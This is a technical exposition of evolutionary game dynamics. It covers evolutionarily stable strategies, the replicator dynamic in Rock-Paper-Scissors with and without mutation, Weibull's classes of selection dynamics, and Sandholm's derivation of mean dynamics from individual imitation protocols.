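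Relative to the center of the Rock-Paper-Scissors triangle, the relative entropy H equals −log 3 − (1/3) log(y₁y₂y₃), so the product of shares that Weibull tracks in that game is a decreasing function of H.

If an ESS x uses every strategy, the difference x·Ay − y·Ay equals −(y − x)·A(y − x). Its sign depends only on the direction from x to y, so the difference is positive for every y other than x, not just for those nearby. Such an ESS therefore attracts every interior path.

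Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, proved an earlier version of the theorem. They assumed a regular ESS, which in a game with linear payoffs means that unused strategies earn strictly less than those in use. They also found that the result fails when generations are discrete, because the population can overshoot the equilibrium.

### Attractors that fail the test

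The converse of the theorem is false. The standard counterexample comes from Zeeman's *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, published in 1980:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Strategy 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Strategy 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

Each row sums to 2, so all strategies earn 2/3 at the center. For small displacements z₁ and z₂ of the first two shares, the replicator dynamic becomes

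dz₁/dt = (17z₁ + 22z₂)/9 and dz₂/dt = −(19z₁ + 23z₂)/9.

The eigenvalues (−1 ± i√2)/3 have negative real part, so nearby paths spiral into the center. But the center is not an ESS, because it earns −4/3 against strategy 1, while strategy 1 earns 0 against itself.

Zeeman explains that the mutants, who are extra users of strategy 1, gain at first but also help strategy 3. Strategy 3 then wipes out the advantage of strategy 1, and strategy 2 displaces strategy 3. The path is a flattened spiral, so H can rise during part of each turn even though the population ends up closer to the center.

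The game has a second attractor. If everyone uses strategy 1, the other two earn −3 and −1, so this state is a strict Nash equilibrium and an ESS. The path leading to the edge rest point (4/5, 0, 1/5) separates the two basins of attraction. The center is therefore not an ESS, because an interior ESS would attract every interior path. *Decompositions of two player games* (2011) gives a range of payoffs with the same combination of a pure ESS and an attracting interior point, along with a four-strategy version.

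Taylor and Jonker already gave an example of a stable state that is not an ESS. The payoff matrix in their example has rows (2, 1, 5), (5, α, 0) and (1, 4, 3). When the interior equilibrium exists, it attracts nearby paths whenever α < 3 but is an ESS only for α < 0.

They worked through α = 1, where a mutant group with 18 users of strategy 1 for every 17 of strategy 2 can invade. At a mutant share ε, the incumbents' average payoff falls by about 0.22ε and the mutants' by only 0.19ε. But within the mutant group, strategy 2 has a much higher payoff than strategy 1, so the mutants' proportions shift, and the population moves sideways and spirals back to equilibrium. The group could keep its advantage only if the members with higher payoffs somehow passed fitness to the others. On this reading, an ESS resists both coordinated groups and individuals acting separately, while an attractor that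 is not an ESS resists only individuals acting separately.

A theorem that Hofbauer and Sigmund credit to Ross Cressman makes this precise. Suppose that individuals can also inherit mixed strategies, so that a group playing a mix keeps its proportions. Then x is an ESS if and only if it is stable in every such population whose types can be combined to give x. Weibull describes a game whose interior equilibrium attracts all interior paths of the ordinary replicator dynamic but is not even neutrally stable. In a population made up only of players of the equilibrium mix and players of one particular pure strategy, the share playing the mix steadily falls.

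### Games without an ESS

No state passes the invasion test in standard or bad Rock-Paper-Scissors, so these games have no ESS and the theorem identifies no attractor. The test also can't be used to predict the closed orbits that occur in the standard game or the heteroclinic cycle that occurs in the bad one.

Some games lack an ESS only because several equilibria do equally well against one another. The game with payoff rows (−1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 0) has the same properties as an example in Weibull's book. Its Nash equilibria are all the states with x₁ = x₂, which form a line segment across the triangle. None is an ESS, because nothing pushes a population displaced along the segment back to where it started. But each equilibrium earns (y₁ − y₂)² more against any state y than y earns against itself, so each is superior to every state off the segment.

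In 1985 Thomas proposed applying the test to a whole set of states. An *evolutionarily stable set* is a closed set in which each state does at least as well against any nearby state as that nearby state does against itself, and strictly better if the nearby state lies outside the set. The segment is such a set, and under the replicator dynamic it is asymptotically stable as a set, although no single point on it is.

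Every member of an evolutionarily stable set is neutrally stable, so bad Rock-Paper-Scissors has no such set. Weibull weakens the definition again by dropping all comparisons within the set. Every game then has a qualifying set, because the whole simplex has no states outside it to compare with. Weibull proves that every qualifying set is asymptotically stable, but the weaker definition can be uninformative. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, the whole triangle is the only asymptotically stable set, so it is the only set that qualifies.

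These sets also do not include all attractors. In the bad game, the boundary of the triangle attracts nearby paths but fails Weibull's weaker test. For example, with w = 1 and l = 2, all-Rock earns less than the population average at nearby states where Paper is more than twice as common as Scissors.

In 1992 Jeroen Swinkels instead restricted which mutants could enter. He considered people or firms that experiment deliberately, and required robustness only against entrants whose strategy is a best reply to the population after they arrive. The center of standard Rock-Paper-Scissors passes this test because extra Rock makes Paper, not Rock, the best reply, and similarly for other entrants. The same argument works when w < l, so the center of the bad game also passes, even though it is unstable under the replicator dynamic.

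### A steady flow of mutants

Now suppose that each individual switches to each of the other two strategies at the rate μ, regardless of payoffs. Strategy i loses individuals at the rate 2μxᵢ and gains them at the rate μ(1 − xᵢ), so the equation becomes

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(Fᵢ(x) − F̄(x)) + μ(1 − 3xᵢ).

The new term pulls every share toward 1/3. It vanishes at the center, which remains a rest point, and it subtracts 3μ from both eigenvalues there. Their real part is now

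(l − w)/6 − 3μ,

which is negative if μ > (l − w)/18. The center of bad Rock-Paper-Scissors is therefore asymptotically stable above this threshold and unstable below it. Mobilia (2009), in *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations*, derived the result for w = 1.

The product of the shares shows what happens farther out. Its logarithm now changes at the rate

((w − l)/2)(3‖x‖² − 1) + μ(1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + 1/x₃ − 9).

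In the bad game, the first term is negative away from the center and drives the population outward. The second term is positive and grows without limit near an edge, so mutation always keeps paths off the boundary. For a small displacement z from the center, the two terms sum to (27μ − (3/2)(l − w))‖z‖², which changes sign at the same threshold.

If μ lies between zero and the threshold, paths cannot settle at the center or reach the edges, and the triangle contains no other rest point. Because the paths lie in a plane, they must then approach a closed orbit. Mobilia shows that a stable limit cycle appears at the threshold through a *Hopf bifurcation*, in which a rest point loses stability and a small closed orbit forms around it. Just below the threshold, the cycle's radius grows with the square root of μ's distance from the threshold.

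With mutation, the limit cycle replaces the heteroclinic cycle, whose laps grow ever longer. The inflow of mutants keeps each strategy's share above a level roughly proportional to μ, so a rare strategy takes at most about (1/w) log(1/μ) to recover, and the laps stop lengthening.

Mobilia simulated the case w = 1 and l = 1.225, where the threshold for μ is 0.0125. At μ = 0.02 the oscillations die out. At μ = 0.01 the shares oscillate around 1/3 with a period of about 10. At μ = 0.001 they swing almost from 0 to 1, and at μ = 0 the swings slow down without limit. In finite populations, chance births and deaths can also sustain large, erratic oscillations around a center that is stable under the equation.

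Mutation can thus stabilize a state that fails the invasion test. The test covers the arrival of one small group of mutants, whereas the term μ(1 − 3xᵢ) constantly pushes the population toward the center. The push must be strong to stabilize the center. With w = 1 and l = 2, the threshold is 1/18, so an individual switches at a total rate of 1/9. During one rotation around the center, which takes about 7.3 units of time, more than half the population would switch at least once without regard to payoffs. Such a rate is plausible for people who experiment often but not for rare genetic mutation.

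### Other patterns of mutation

Toupo and Strogatz (2015), in *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, asked whether the limit cycle depends on every strategy mutating into every other. They set w = 1 and allowed mutation along only some of the six possible routes, all at the same rate μ. The last column of the table shows the results of their formulas for l = 2.

| Mutation routes | Threshold for μ | Value when l = 2 |
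|---|---|---|
| Rock to Paper only | about (l − 1)/3 for l near 1 | 0.28 |
| Rock to Paper and Paper to Rock | (l − 1)/6 | 0.17 |
| Rock to Paper to Scissors to Rock | (l − 1)/9 | 0.11 |
| All six routes | (l − 1)/18 | 0.056 |

For patterns that leave the center a rest point, the threshold is μ = (l − 1)/(3k), where k is the number of routes. Toupo and Strogatz noticed this rule by working through the cases and then derived it. Each route drains one strategy at the rate μ, which subtracts μ from the sum of the two eigenvalues. The real part of each eigenvalue is (l − 1)/6 without mutation, and k routes lower it by kμ/2, so it reaches zero at the threshold.

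Mutation along a single route, from one strategy to one other, moves the equilibrium away from the center. Rock-to-Paper mutation reinforces the natural direction of the cycle, and Paper-to-Rock mutation opposes it. The two lead to different equilibria but have exactly the same threshold, which Toupo and Strogatz could not explain. Paper-to-Rock mutation also allows a new outcome, in which Rock and Paper coexist without Scissors. This happens when the mutation is fast enough, above roughly 0.66 for l = 2, to keep so much Rock present that Scissors dies out.

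In every pattern they examined, stable limit cycles exist for mutation rates and values of l − 1 arbitrarily close to zero. They proved this for single routes and for patterns that preserve the center, but left the general case open. *Evolutionary dynamics with random payoff matrices* (2024) reports a related proof of Hopf bifurcations with three or more strategies. It covers stable limit cycles for a class of circulant payoff matrices, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

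According to *Strictly dominated strategies*, a global Lyapunov function rules out cycles even with mutation if the payoff matrix is symmetric and the mutation rate depends only on the strategy that individuals switch to. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025) finds that random fluctuations in payoffs also produce a limit cycle in the bad game. With these fluctuations, the center still loses stability exactly at w = l, whereas mutation moves the threshold.

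### Errors in reproduction

Toupo and Strogatz also left open what happens if mutation occurs at birth, when offspring fail to inherit the parent's strategy. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, took up this case. If an offspring differs from its parent with probability q, strategies with more offspring also produce more mutants. The equation is

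dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ qᵢⱼxⱼFⱼ(x) − xᵢF̄(x),

where qᵢⱼ is the probability that the offspring of a j-user uses i. It equals 1 − q for i = j and q/2 otherwise.

Payoffs are now birth rates, so adding a constant b to all of them matters. It adds the term (bq/2)(1 − 3xᵢ), which is Mobilia's mutation term with μ = bq/2. With w = 1, the real part of the eigenvalues at the center becomes

(2 + 3q)(l − 1)/12 − 3bq/2.

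If b = 0 and l > 1, this is positive for every q, so no amount of error stabilizes the center. But some payoffs are then negative, and Chakraborty and colleagues have to artificially keep shares from falling below zero. With b = 3 and l = 2, all payoffs are at least 1, and the center is stable for q above 2/51, or about 0.039. Below that value they again find a limit cycle.

The answer to the open question therefore depends on how much of an individual's reproduction is independent of the game. If b becomes very large while bq/2 stays fixed at μ, the threshold for μ approaches (l − 1)/18, as in Mobilia's model. *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation* (Bauer, Broom and Alonso, 2019) obtains the additive term through the same kind of limit, in which selection and mutation both become weak.

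### Vanishing mutation

When an equilibrium is only neutrally stable under the replicator dynamic, even a very small flow of mutants changes the outcome. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, the real part of the eigenvalues becomes −3μ, so the closed orbits turn into inward spirals for any positive mutation rate μ. *Stability by Mutation in Evolutionary Games* (Bomze and Bürger, 1995) studies populations whose members may use any mixed strategy. Without mutation, such models typically have continuous families of equilibria. Mutation replaces the neutrally stable families with isolated, asymptotically stable equilibria.

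In the game with a line segment of equilibria, all payoffs are equal on the segment x₁ = x₂, so only mutation moves the population along it. With the term μ(1 − 3xᵢ), every path converges to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), however small μ is. Payoffs lead the population to the segment, and the mutation pattern determines which point it reaches there, so a pattern that favored the third strategy would lead to a different point.

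Small mutation rates can also serve to pick out equilibria. Hofbauer and Sigmund use the same added term, with a general number of strategies n in place of 3, to prove that Nash equilibria exist. The term pushes the flow inward at the boundary, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees an interior rest point. Setting the equation to zero there gives

Fᵢ − F̄ = nμ − μ/xᵢ < nμ

for every strategy. No strategy beats the average by more than nμ, and as μ goes to zero the rest points can accumulate only at Nash equilibria. Boylan (1990), in *Equilibria Resistant to Mutation*, turned this kind of limit into a solution concept and called the result an evolutionary equilibrium.

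Bauer and colleagues apply the idea to several populations, where no mixed equilibrium is asymptotically stable under the standard replicator dynamic. They call a point *attracting* if asymptotically stable rest points of the dynamic with mutation approach it as mutation vanishes. Every ESS is attracting, but some attracting points are not ESSs. In Matching Pennies, for example, adding the mutation term M(1/2 − x) to the first population's equation and its counterpart to the second's changes the eigenvalues at the even split from ±i to −M ± i, so the equilibrium is asymptotically stable for every M > 0.

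In the two-population Hawk-Dove game, the same kind of mutation toward the mixed equilibrium changes the eigenvalues from ±2/3 to ±2/3 − M, so the equilibrium remains a saddle point until M exceeds 2/3. Bauer and colleagues prove that an interior equilibrium whose eigenvalues all have nonzero real parts cannot be an attracting limit.

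## Weibull's classes of selection dynamics

The replicator dynamic sets each strategy's growth rate equal to its excess payoff. Few accounts of how people change their habits imply this exact rule, and a small change in how people imitate one another changes the equation. Weibull therefore looks for predictions that hold across a wide range of dynamics. He classifies selection dynamics by how closely growth rates follow payoffs, and works out which properties of the replicator dynamic still hold when growth rates follow payoffs less closely.

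### Growth rates and payoffs

Weibull writes every selection dynamic as

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢgᵢ(x),

where gᵢ(x) is the growth rate of strategy i's share. He calls the function g *regular* if it meets two conditions. Growth rates at two states may differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states, which rules out jumps. Also, g(x)·x must be zero at every state, so that the shares keep summing to one. Exactly one path then runs through each state, and it never leaves the simplex. Absent strategies stay absent, and a strategy in use never disappears completely, although its share may tend to zero. The mutation terms of the previous section are not regular in this sense, because they bring absent strategies back.

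A dynamic in which the worst strategy always took over could still be regular. Weibull adds a connection to payoffs in three ways:

- *Payoff monotonic:* strategies with higher payoffs have higher growth rates, so gᵢ > gⱼ exactly when Fᵢ > Fⱼ.
- *Payoff positive:* strategies that earn more than average grow, those that earn less shrink, and those that earn exactly the average do neither.
- *Weakly payoff positive:* whenever some strategy earns more than average, at least one such strategy has a positive growth rate.

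The definitions of two narrower classes also compare mixes of strategies. The growth rate of a mix y is y·g(x), the average of the strategies' growth rates weighted by y.

- *Aggregate monotonic:* mixes with higher payoffs have higher growth rates. This class comes from Samuelson and Zhang (1992), in *Evolutionary stability in asymmetric games*.
- *Convex monotonic:* whenever a mix earns more than a pure strategy, the mix has the higher growth rate. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, introduced this condition because it guarantees that strictly dominated pure strategies die out.

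Convex monotonicity is easiest to check when growth rates depend only on payoffs. Let gᵢ be f(Fᵢ) minus the population average of f, for some increasing function f. Viossat (2011) points out in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* that this dynamic is convex monotonic exactly when f is convex, and aggregate monotonic exactly when f is linear. In *Evolutionary dynamics and dominated strategies*, Viossat (2015) compares f to a gambler's utility function. A gambler with a convex utility function prefers a lottery to a sure payment of the same expected value, and a dynamic with a convex f likewise favors a mixed strategy over a pure strategy with the same payoff.

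### A state at which the classes differ

With two strategies, payoff monotonicity and payoff positivity coincide. The excess payoff of strategy 1 is x₂(F₁ − F₂), so earning more than average is the same as earning more than the other strategy. Every dynamic in either class therefore has the same outcomes as the replicator dynamic in the Prisoner's Dilemma, coordination and Hawk-Dove games.

With three strategies, a strategy can earn more than the average without being the best. Suppose strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn 0, 2 and 3 regardless of what others do, and a third of the population uses each. The average payoff is 5/3. The table shows the growth rates at this state under four dynamics.

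| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator dynamic | −5/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Squared payoffs | −13/3 | −1/3 | 14/3 |
| Extra switching from 1 to 2 | −3 | 5/3 | 4/3 |
| Weakly payoff positive only | 1 | 1 | −2 |

In the second row, f(F) = F². The growth rates have the same order as the payoffs, and f is convex, so the dynamic is both payoff monotonic and convex monotonic. But strategy 2 earns more than average and still shrinks, because squaring gives strategy 3 such a large lead. The dynamic is therefore not payoff positive.

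The third row adds to the replicator dynamic a flow of people from strategy 1 to strategy 2, perhaps because strategy 2 is easy to copy. The flow equals 12x₁x₂ times strategy 2's excess payoff when that payoff is positive, and zero otherwise. The flow never reverses the sign of a growth rate, because strategy 1 earns less than average whenever anyone uses another strategy. The dynamic is therefore payoff positive, but not payoff monotonic, because strategy 2 grows faster than strategy 3 while earning less.

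The rates in the last row satisfy only the weak condition. Strategy 2 earns more than average and grows, which is enough, even though the worst strategy also grows and the best one shrinks.

### Which classes contain which

Every aggregate monotonic dynamic is convex monotonic, and every convex monotonic dynamic is payoff monotonic, because each successive definition restricts fewer pairs of mixes. Aggregate monotonic dynamics are also payoff positive, because the population's own mix x has the average payoff and a growth rate of zero, so comparing strategy i with x determines the sign of gᵢ. For convex monotonic dynamics, the same comparison shows only that strategies earning less than average shrink.

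All dynamics in these classes are weakly payoff positive. For payoff positive dynamics this is immediate. For a payoff monotonic dynamic, suppose that some strategy earns more than average. If all strategies in use earn the same, they have the same growth rate, which must be zero because g(x)·x = 0. Any strategy that earns more is then unused, and its growth rate is higher than theirs and so positive. If the strategies in use earn different amounts, the best of them grows faster than the worst. Their weighted average growth rate is zero, so the best must have a positive rate, and it earns more than average.

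The inclusions depend on reading the definitions as two-way conditions, so that equal payoffs also imply equal growth rates. Samuelson and Zhang define monotonicity that way but state aggregate monotonicity as a one-way implication, which Viossat suspects is a typographical error. In his example, strategy 1 always earns 1, while strategy 2 earns 1 against strategy 1 and 0 against itself. The dynamic dx₁/dt = x₁x₂ satisfies the one-way version of aggregate monotonicity. But when everyone uses strategy 1, the payoffs are equal and the growth rates are 0 and −1, so the dynamic is not monotonic.

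Samuelson and Zhang proved that under aggregate monotonicity, growth rates must have the form gᵢ = a(x)(Fᵢ − F̄) for some positive function a. Weibull sketches a geometric argument using a small circle of mixes y around an interior state x, or a sphere in higher dimensions. Payoff y·F and growth rate y·g are both linear in y, so each has a single maximum on the circle. By aggregate monotonicity, the order of the mixes is the same by either measure, so the two maxima coincide, and F and g must point in the same direction within the simplex. The condition g(x)·x = 0 then fixes the additive constant.

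In a single population, every aggregate monotonic dynamic therefore has the same paths as the replicator dynamic and differs only in speed. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, the orbits are still closed, but the time averages may change. If the population moves more slowly where Rock is common, Rock's average share over time will exceed one third.

With several populations, each has its own function a, so the paths can change too. Weibull shows that in Matching Pennies, a suitable choice of the two functions can turn the direction of motion to any angle within a 90-degree cone, except on the lines where either population is evenly split. Ritzberger and Weibull proved that no interior state is asymptotically stable if each population's function never decreases as that population's average payoff rises. This result does not cover Maynard Smith's adjusted dynamic, because it divides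 by the average payoff.

### Stability and Nash equilibrium

The weak condition is enough to preserve the main links between the replicator dynamic and Nash equilibrium. Under any weakly payoff positive dynamic, Weibull proves, the following states are Nash equilibria:

- every rest point at which all strategies are in use;
- every Lyapunov stable state;
- every state to which an interior path converges.

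The proof follows the one for the replicator dynamic. Let x be a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium. Some strategy then earns more than average at x, so at least one such strategy j has gⱼ(x) > 0. Strategies in use at a rest point have zero growth rates, so j must be unused at x, which is impossible if x is interior. By continuity, gⱼ stays positive at every state near x, so x is unstable and no interior path can converge to it.

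The proof assumes only that at least one successful strategy grows. It does not use the ranking of the other strategies, so it covers dynamics as erratic as the one in the last row of the table.

Payoff monotonic and payoff positive dynamics have the same rest points as the replicator dynamic, and these include every Nash equilibrium. Under a weakly payoff positive dynamic, a Nash equilibrium need not be a rest point, because a population may drift away from it when all the population's strategies earn the same payoff. In Weibull's example, one population gains by matching the other, which is indifferent between its strategies. If the indifferent population drifts toward its first strategy, most of the game's Nash equilibria are no longer rest points, and the only stable state has both populations using their first strategies.

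### The acute-angle condition

The relative entropy argument for evolutionarily stable states also extends to other selection dynamics. At a population state y, the relative entropy of x changes at the rate −Σxᵢgᵢ(y) = −g(y)·x. Weibull concludes that x is asymptotically stable if

g(y)·x > 0

at every other state y near x, and unstable if the inequality is reversed.

The growth-rate vector g(y) is perpendicular to y, because g(y)·y = 0. The condition requires g(y) to make an acute angle with x, so on balance the strategies that x uses more than y does must be growing. Under the replicator dynamic, g(y)·x equals x·Ay − y·Ay, and the condition becomes local superiority, which defines an ESS. The condition plays the same role for other dynamics, but there it depends on growth rates as well as payoffs. It is sufficient but not necessary for x to attract nearby paths, because the center of Zeeman's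 game attracts them under the replicator dynamic without satisfying it.

If x is a corner where everyone uses strategy i, then g(y)·x equals gᵢ(y), and the condition requires strategy i to grow at every nearby state. Near a strict Nash equilibrium, only strategy i earns more than average, so under weak payoff positivity it must grow. Every strict equilibrium is therefore asymptotically stable under every weakly payoff positive dynamic.

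### Stable faces

Many games have no strict equilibrium, but a population may still settle on a subset of strategies. Weibull calls a set H of pure strategies *closed under weakly better replies* if, at every state that uses only strategies in H, every strategy outside H earns less than average. For such a set, the face of the simplex where only strategies in H are used is asymptotically stable under any payoff positive dynamic, because outside strategies have negative growth rates everywhere on the face. The face is closed and bounded, so by continuity these rates lie below some −δ < 0 throughout a neighborhood of the face, and the outside shares shrink exponentially.

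With one population, a face can be stable without meeting this condition. Suppose that strategies 1 and 2 form a coordination game with payoffs 2x₁ and x₂, and that strategy 3 earns 1.8x₁ when rare. At an even split between strategies 1 and 2, strategy 3 earns 0.9, more than the average of 0.75. But under the replicator dynamic, every path on the edge between strategies 1 and 2 converges to a rest point, at x₁ = 0, 1/3 or 1, and strategy 3 earns less than average at all three. Strategy 3 therefore gains only temporarily, and the edge still attracts nearby paths.

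This no longer holds with two populations, because one population may use strategy 2 while the other uses strategy 1. Users of strategy 2 then earn 0, whereas strategy 3 would earn 1.8 and spread. Weibull shows that, with multiple populations, a face is asymptotically stable under a payoff positive dynamic if and only if it is closed under weakly better replies. The same faces are therefore asymptotically stable under all payoff positive dynamics.

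The agreement covers only nearby starting states. In one of Weibull's games, the first player can take an outside option that gives each player a payoff of 2, or enter a coordination game whose better equilibrium gives the first player a payoff of 3. That strict equilibrium is the only minimal stable face. But under the standard replicator dynamic, a fairly large set of interior paths converges to equilibria in which the first population takes the outside option.

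### Rival conditions

Several authors defined similar classes under different names. Nachbar (1990), in *"Evolutionary" selection dynamics in games*, used "relative monotonicity" for payoff monotonicity and "sign-preserving" for payoff positivity. Daniel Friedman (1991) called payoff monotonicity "order compatibility". He also proved, in a more general setting, that asymptotically stable states are Nash equilibria. Weibull's weak condition extends this result to Lyapunov stable states and to dynamics that satisfy neither of Nachbar's conditions.

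Swinkels (1991), in *Adjustment Dynamics and Rational Play in Games*, places a condition on the motion as a whole. As Weibull restates it, the sum of xᵢgᵢFᵢ must never be negative, so the direction of motion never makes an obtuse angle with the payoff vector. Sandholm's positive correlation is a stricter version. Payoff positive dynamics satisfy Swinkels's condition because this sum equals the sum of xᵢgᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄), which has no negative terms. Payoff monotonic dynamics also satisfy it, because every growing strategy earns at least as much as every shrinking one.

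Neither Swinkels's class nor the weakly payoff positive class contains the other. For the rates in the last row of the table, the sum is (0 + 2 − 6)/3 = −4/3, which violates Swinkels's condition. A population that never moves satisfies the condition but is not weakly payoff positive.

Under Swinkels's condition, every convex asymptotically stable set contains a *strategically stable* set, which is a minimal closed set of Nash equilibria that is robust to all small mistakes by the players. Game theorists had introduced this demanding concept for fully rational players. The result can fail if the asymptotically stable set is not convex. For example, under some aggregate monotonic dynamics, the boundary of the square in Matching Pennies attracts nearby paths but contains no Nash equilibrium.

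Ritzberger and Weibull (1993), in *Evolutionary Selection in Normal Form Games*, characterized the stable faces for aggregate monotonic dynamics and showed that each contains a strategically stable set. The version published in *Econometrica* (1995) covers a wider class, in which strategies that earn less than average must lose population share but those that earn more need not gain it. The proof that strategies outside the face die out uses only the condition on below-average strategies. The class includes all payoff positive dynamics and all convex monotonic ones, but not all payoff monotonic ones, since a strategy with a below-average payoff can grow when f is concave.

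### Paths that do not converge

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the center is the only Nash equilibrium, so under any weakly payoff positive dynamic, an interior path either converges to the center or does not converge. The result on faces does not narrow the possibilities further, because no proper subset of the strategies is closed under weakly better replies.

If the dynamic is smooth, payoff monotonicity restricts motion near the center. Each difference gᵢ − gⱼ has the same sign as Fᵢ − Fⱼ, so to first order it is a nonnegative multiple of Fᵢ − Fⱼ. Taken in cyclic order, the three differences sum to zero for both g and F, so the three multiples are equal. The dynamic's linear approximation at the center is therefore a multiple of the replicator dynamic's. If that multiple is positive, the center attracts nearby paths in the good game and repels them in the bad one.

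The restriction fails farther from the center. In the bad game with w = 1 and l = 2, let f(F) = e^F, so that the dynamic is convex monotonic. Near the all-Rock corner, Paper grows at the rate e − 1 ≈ 1.72 and Scissors shrinks at the rate 1 − e⁻² ≈ 0.86. Scissors then recovers at the next corner in about half the time it spent shrinking, so each stay near a corner is shorter than the last and the population moves away from the edges. Under the replicator dynamic, each stay was twice as long as the last. Since the center still repels, every other interior path must approach a closed orbit between the center and the boundary. Viossat uses a convex f to produce the same pattern in a general bad game.

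The next example uses the good game with w = 2 and l = 1 and the function f(F) = −e^(−F), which is increasing and concave. Its paths are those of the previous example run backward, with two strategies relabeled. The center and the heteroclinic cycle around the boundary each attract nearby paths. The acute-angle condition holds near the center but fails near the corners, where g(y)·x is about −0.28. The same center attracts every interior path under the replicator dynamic, so an ESS that uses every strategy can lose its global attraction under another payoff monotonic dynamic.

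If a game is simple enough, one can prove that every dynamic in the class converges. Nachbar showed that every dynamic he considered converges in games that players can solve by repeatedly deleting dominated strategies. In small games, this holds even when the deletions rely on weak dominance. The result does not apply to Rock-Paper-Scissors, which has no dominated strategies.

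## From individual revisions to a differential equation

Weibull's classes restrict growth rates without specifying how individuals produce them. Sandholm derives growth rates from the choices of a large but finite number of people.

### Clocks and switch rates

Sandholm makes two assumptions about these people. *Inertia* means that they reconsider their strategy only occasionally, because the game is one of many things that need their attention. *Myopia* means that they respond to current conditions without forecasting what others will do. Each assumption makes the other more reasonable. If others rarely switch, a strategy that does well now will probably still do well a little later, so people gain little by forecasting.

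In the model, each of N agents has a random alarm clock. The waiting times between rings are exponentially distributed with rate R, so a clock rings R times per unit of time on average, and the chance of a ring in the next instant doesn't depend on when the last one came. When the clock of an agent playing i rings, the agent switches to another strategy j with probability ρᵢⱼ/R and otherwise stays with i. The *revision protocol* gives the switch rates ρᵢⱼ as functions of the current payoffs and the population state. R only has to be large enough that the switching probabilities add up to at most one. Doubling R makes the clocks ring twice as often but halves the chance of a switch at each ring, so the switch rates stay the same.

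*Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation* (Björnerstedt and Weibull, 1996) gives an earlier form of this device, which Weibull also sets out in his book. In this form, a user of strategy i reviews it at a rate rᵢ and then picks strategy j with probability pᵢⱼ, and both may depend on the population state. The switch rate from i to j is therefore ρᵢⱼ = rᵢpᵢⱼ. Conversely, any set of switch rates can be written in the earlier form by having everyone review at the rate R and setting pᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ/R.

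The two schemes are therefore equally general, but Weibull works out only cases of imitation in a single population, where people copy strategies already in use. Sandholm defines the protocol separately from the game, so one can combine it with any population game. He also includes protocols that let people adopt strategies nobody is using. The next section classifies these protocols.

### Counting the switches

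Each ring either leaves the state unchanged or moves a share of 1/N from one strategy to another. The next ring belongs to a user of strategy i with probability xᵢ, so it produces a switch from i to j with probability xᵢρᵢⱼ/R. Because this probability depends only on the current state, the population state is a Markov process on the grid of states whose shares are multiples of 1/N.

In the population as a whole, clocks ring at the rate NR. During a short time dt, the expected number of switches from i to j is NR dt times xᵢρᵢⱼ/R, or Nxᵢρᵢⱼ dt. Adding up the arrivals at strategy i, subtracting the departures and dividing by N dt gives the *mean dynamic*:

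dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼρⱼᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ.

The first sum is the inflow to strategy i and the second term is the outflow. An unused strategy has no outflow, so its share never falls below zero. If the right-hand side is Lipschitz continuous, which is the no-jumps condition Weibull places on growth rates, exactly one path leads forward from each state.

The mean dynamic describes only expected motion. At a rest point, inflow and outflow balance for every strategy, but individuals may still be switching.

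### Three rules with the same equation

Dirk Helbing and Karl Schlag proposed a protocol that Sandholm calls *pairwise proportional imitation*. When an agent's clock rings, the agent picks another member of the population at random and compares payoffs. If the other person earns more, the agent copies that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Writing [a]₊ for a if a is positive and 0 otherwise, the switch rate is

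ρᵢⱼ = xⱼ[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊.

The factor xⱼ is the chance of meeting a user of strategy j, so the agent doesn't need to know it. Substituting this rate into the mean dynamic gives

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ([Fᵢ − Fⱼ]₊ − [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊).

For any number a, [a]₊ − [−a]₊ = a, so the difference in parentheses is Fᵢ − Fⱼ. Its average, weighted by the shares xⱼ, is Fᵢ − F̄. This gives dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄), the replicator dynamic that biologists derive from births and deaths. The average payoff appears in the equation even though no agent calculates it. According to Sandholm, protocols that require agents to know the average payoff are too demanding for most applications.

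*Imitation driven by dissatisfaction* uses less information. An agent looks only at their own payoff, and the lower it is, the more often they copy someone at random. Weibull describes the person copied as "the first man they meet in the street". If everyone reviewed equally often, this copying would leave the expected shares unchanged. Suppose instead that agents playing strategy i review at rate K − Fᵢ, where K is at least as high as any payoff, so that they switch to strategy j at rate ρᵢⱼ = (K − Fᵢ)xⱼ. The inflow to strategy i is xᵢ(K − F̄) and the outflow is xᵢ(K − Fᵢ), so the net flow is again xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄).

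Under *imitation of success*, an agent looks only at the payoff of the person they meet, and the switch rate is ρᵢⱼ = xⱼ(Fⱼ − K), where K is now at most the lowest payoff. The inflow to strategy i is xᵢ(Fᵢ − K) and the outflow is xᵢ(F̄ − K), so the net change is again xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄). Sandholm (2005) lists all three protocols as sources of the replicator dynamic in *Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*.

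The table compares the rules in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors when 50% of the population plays Rock, 30% plays Paper and 20% plays Scissors. K is 1 for the dissatisfaction rule and −1 for the success rule. The flows are shares of the whole population per unit of time.

| Rule | Payoffs the agent observes | Flow into Paper | Flow out of Paper | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise proportional imitation | Own and other's | 0.090 | 0 | 0.09 |
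| Imitation driven by dissatisfaction | Own | 0.237 | 0.147 | 0.09 |
| Imitation of success | Other's | 0.273 | 0.183 | 0.09 |

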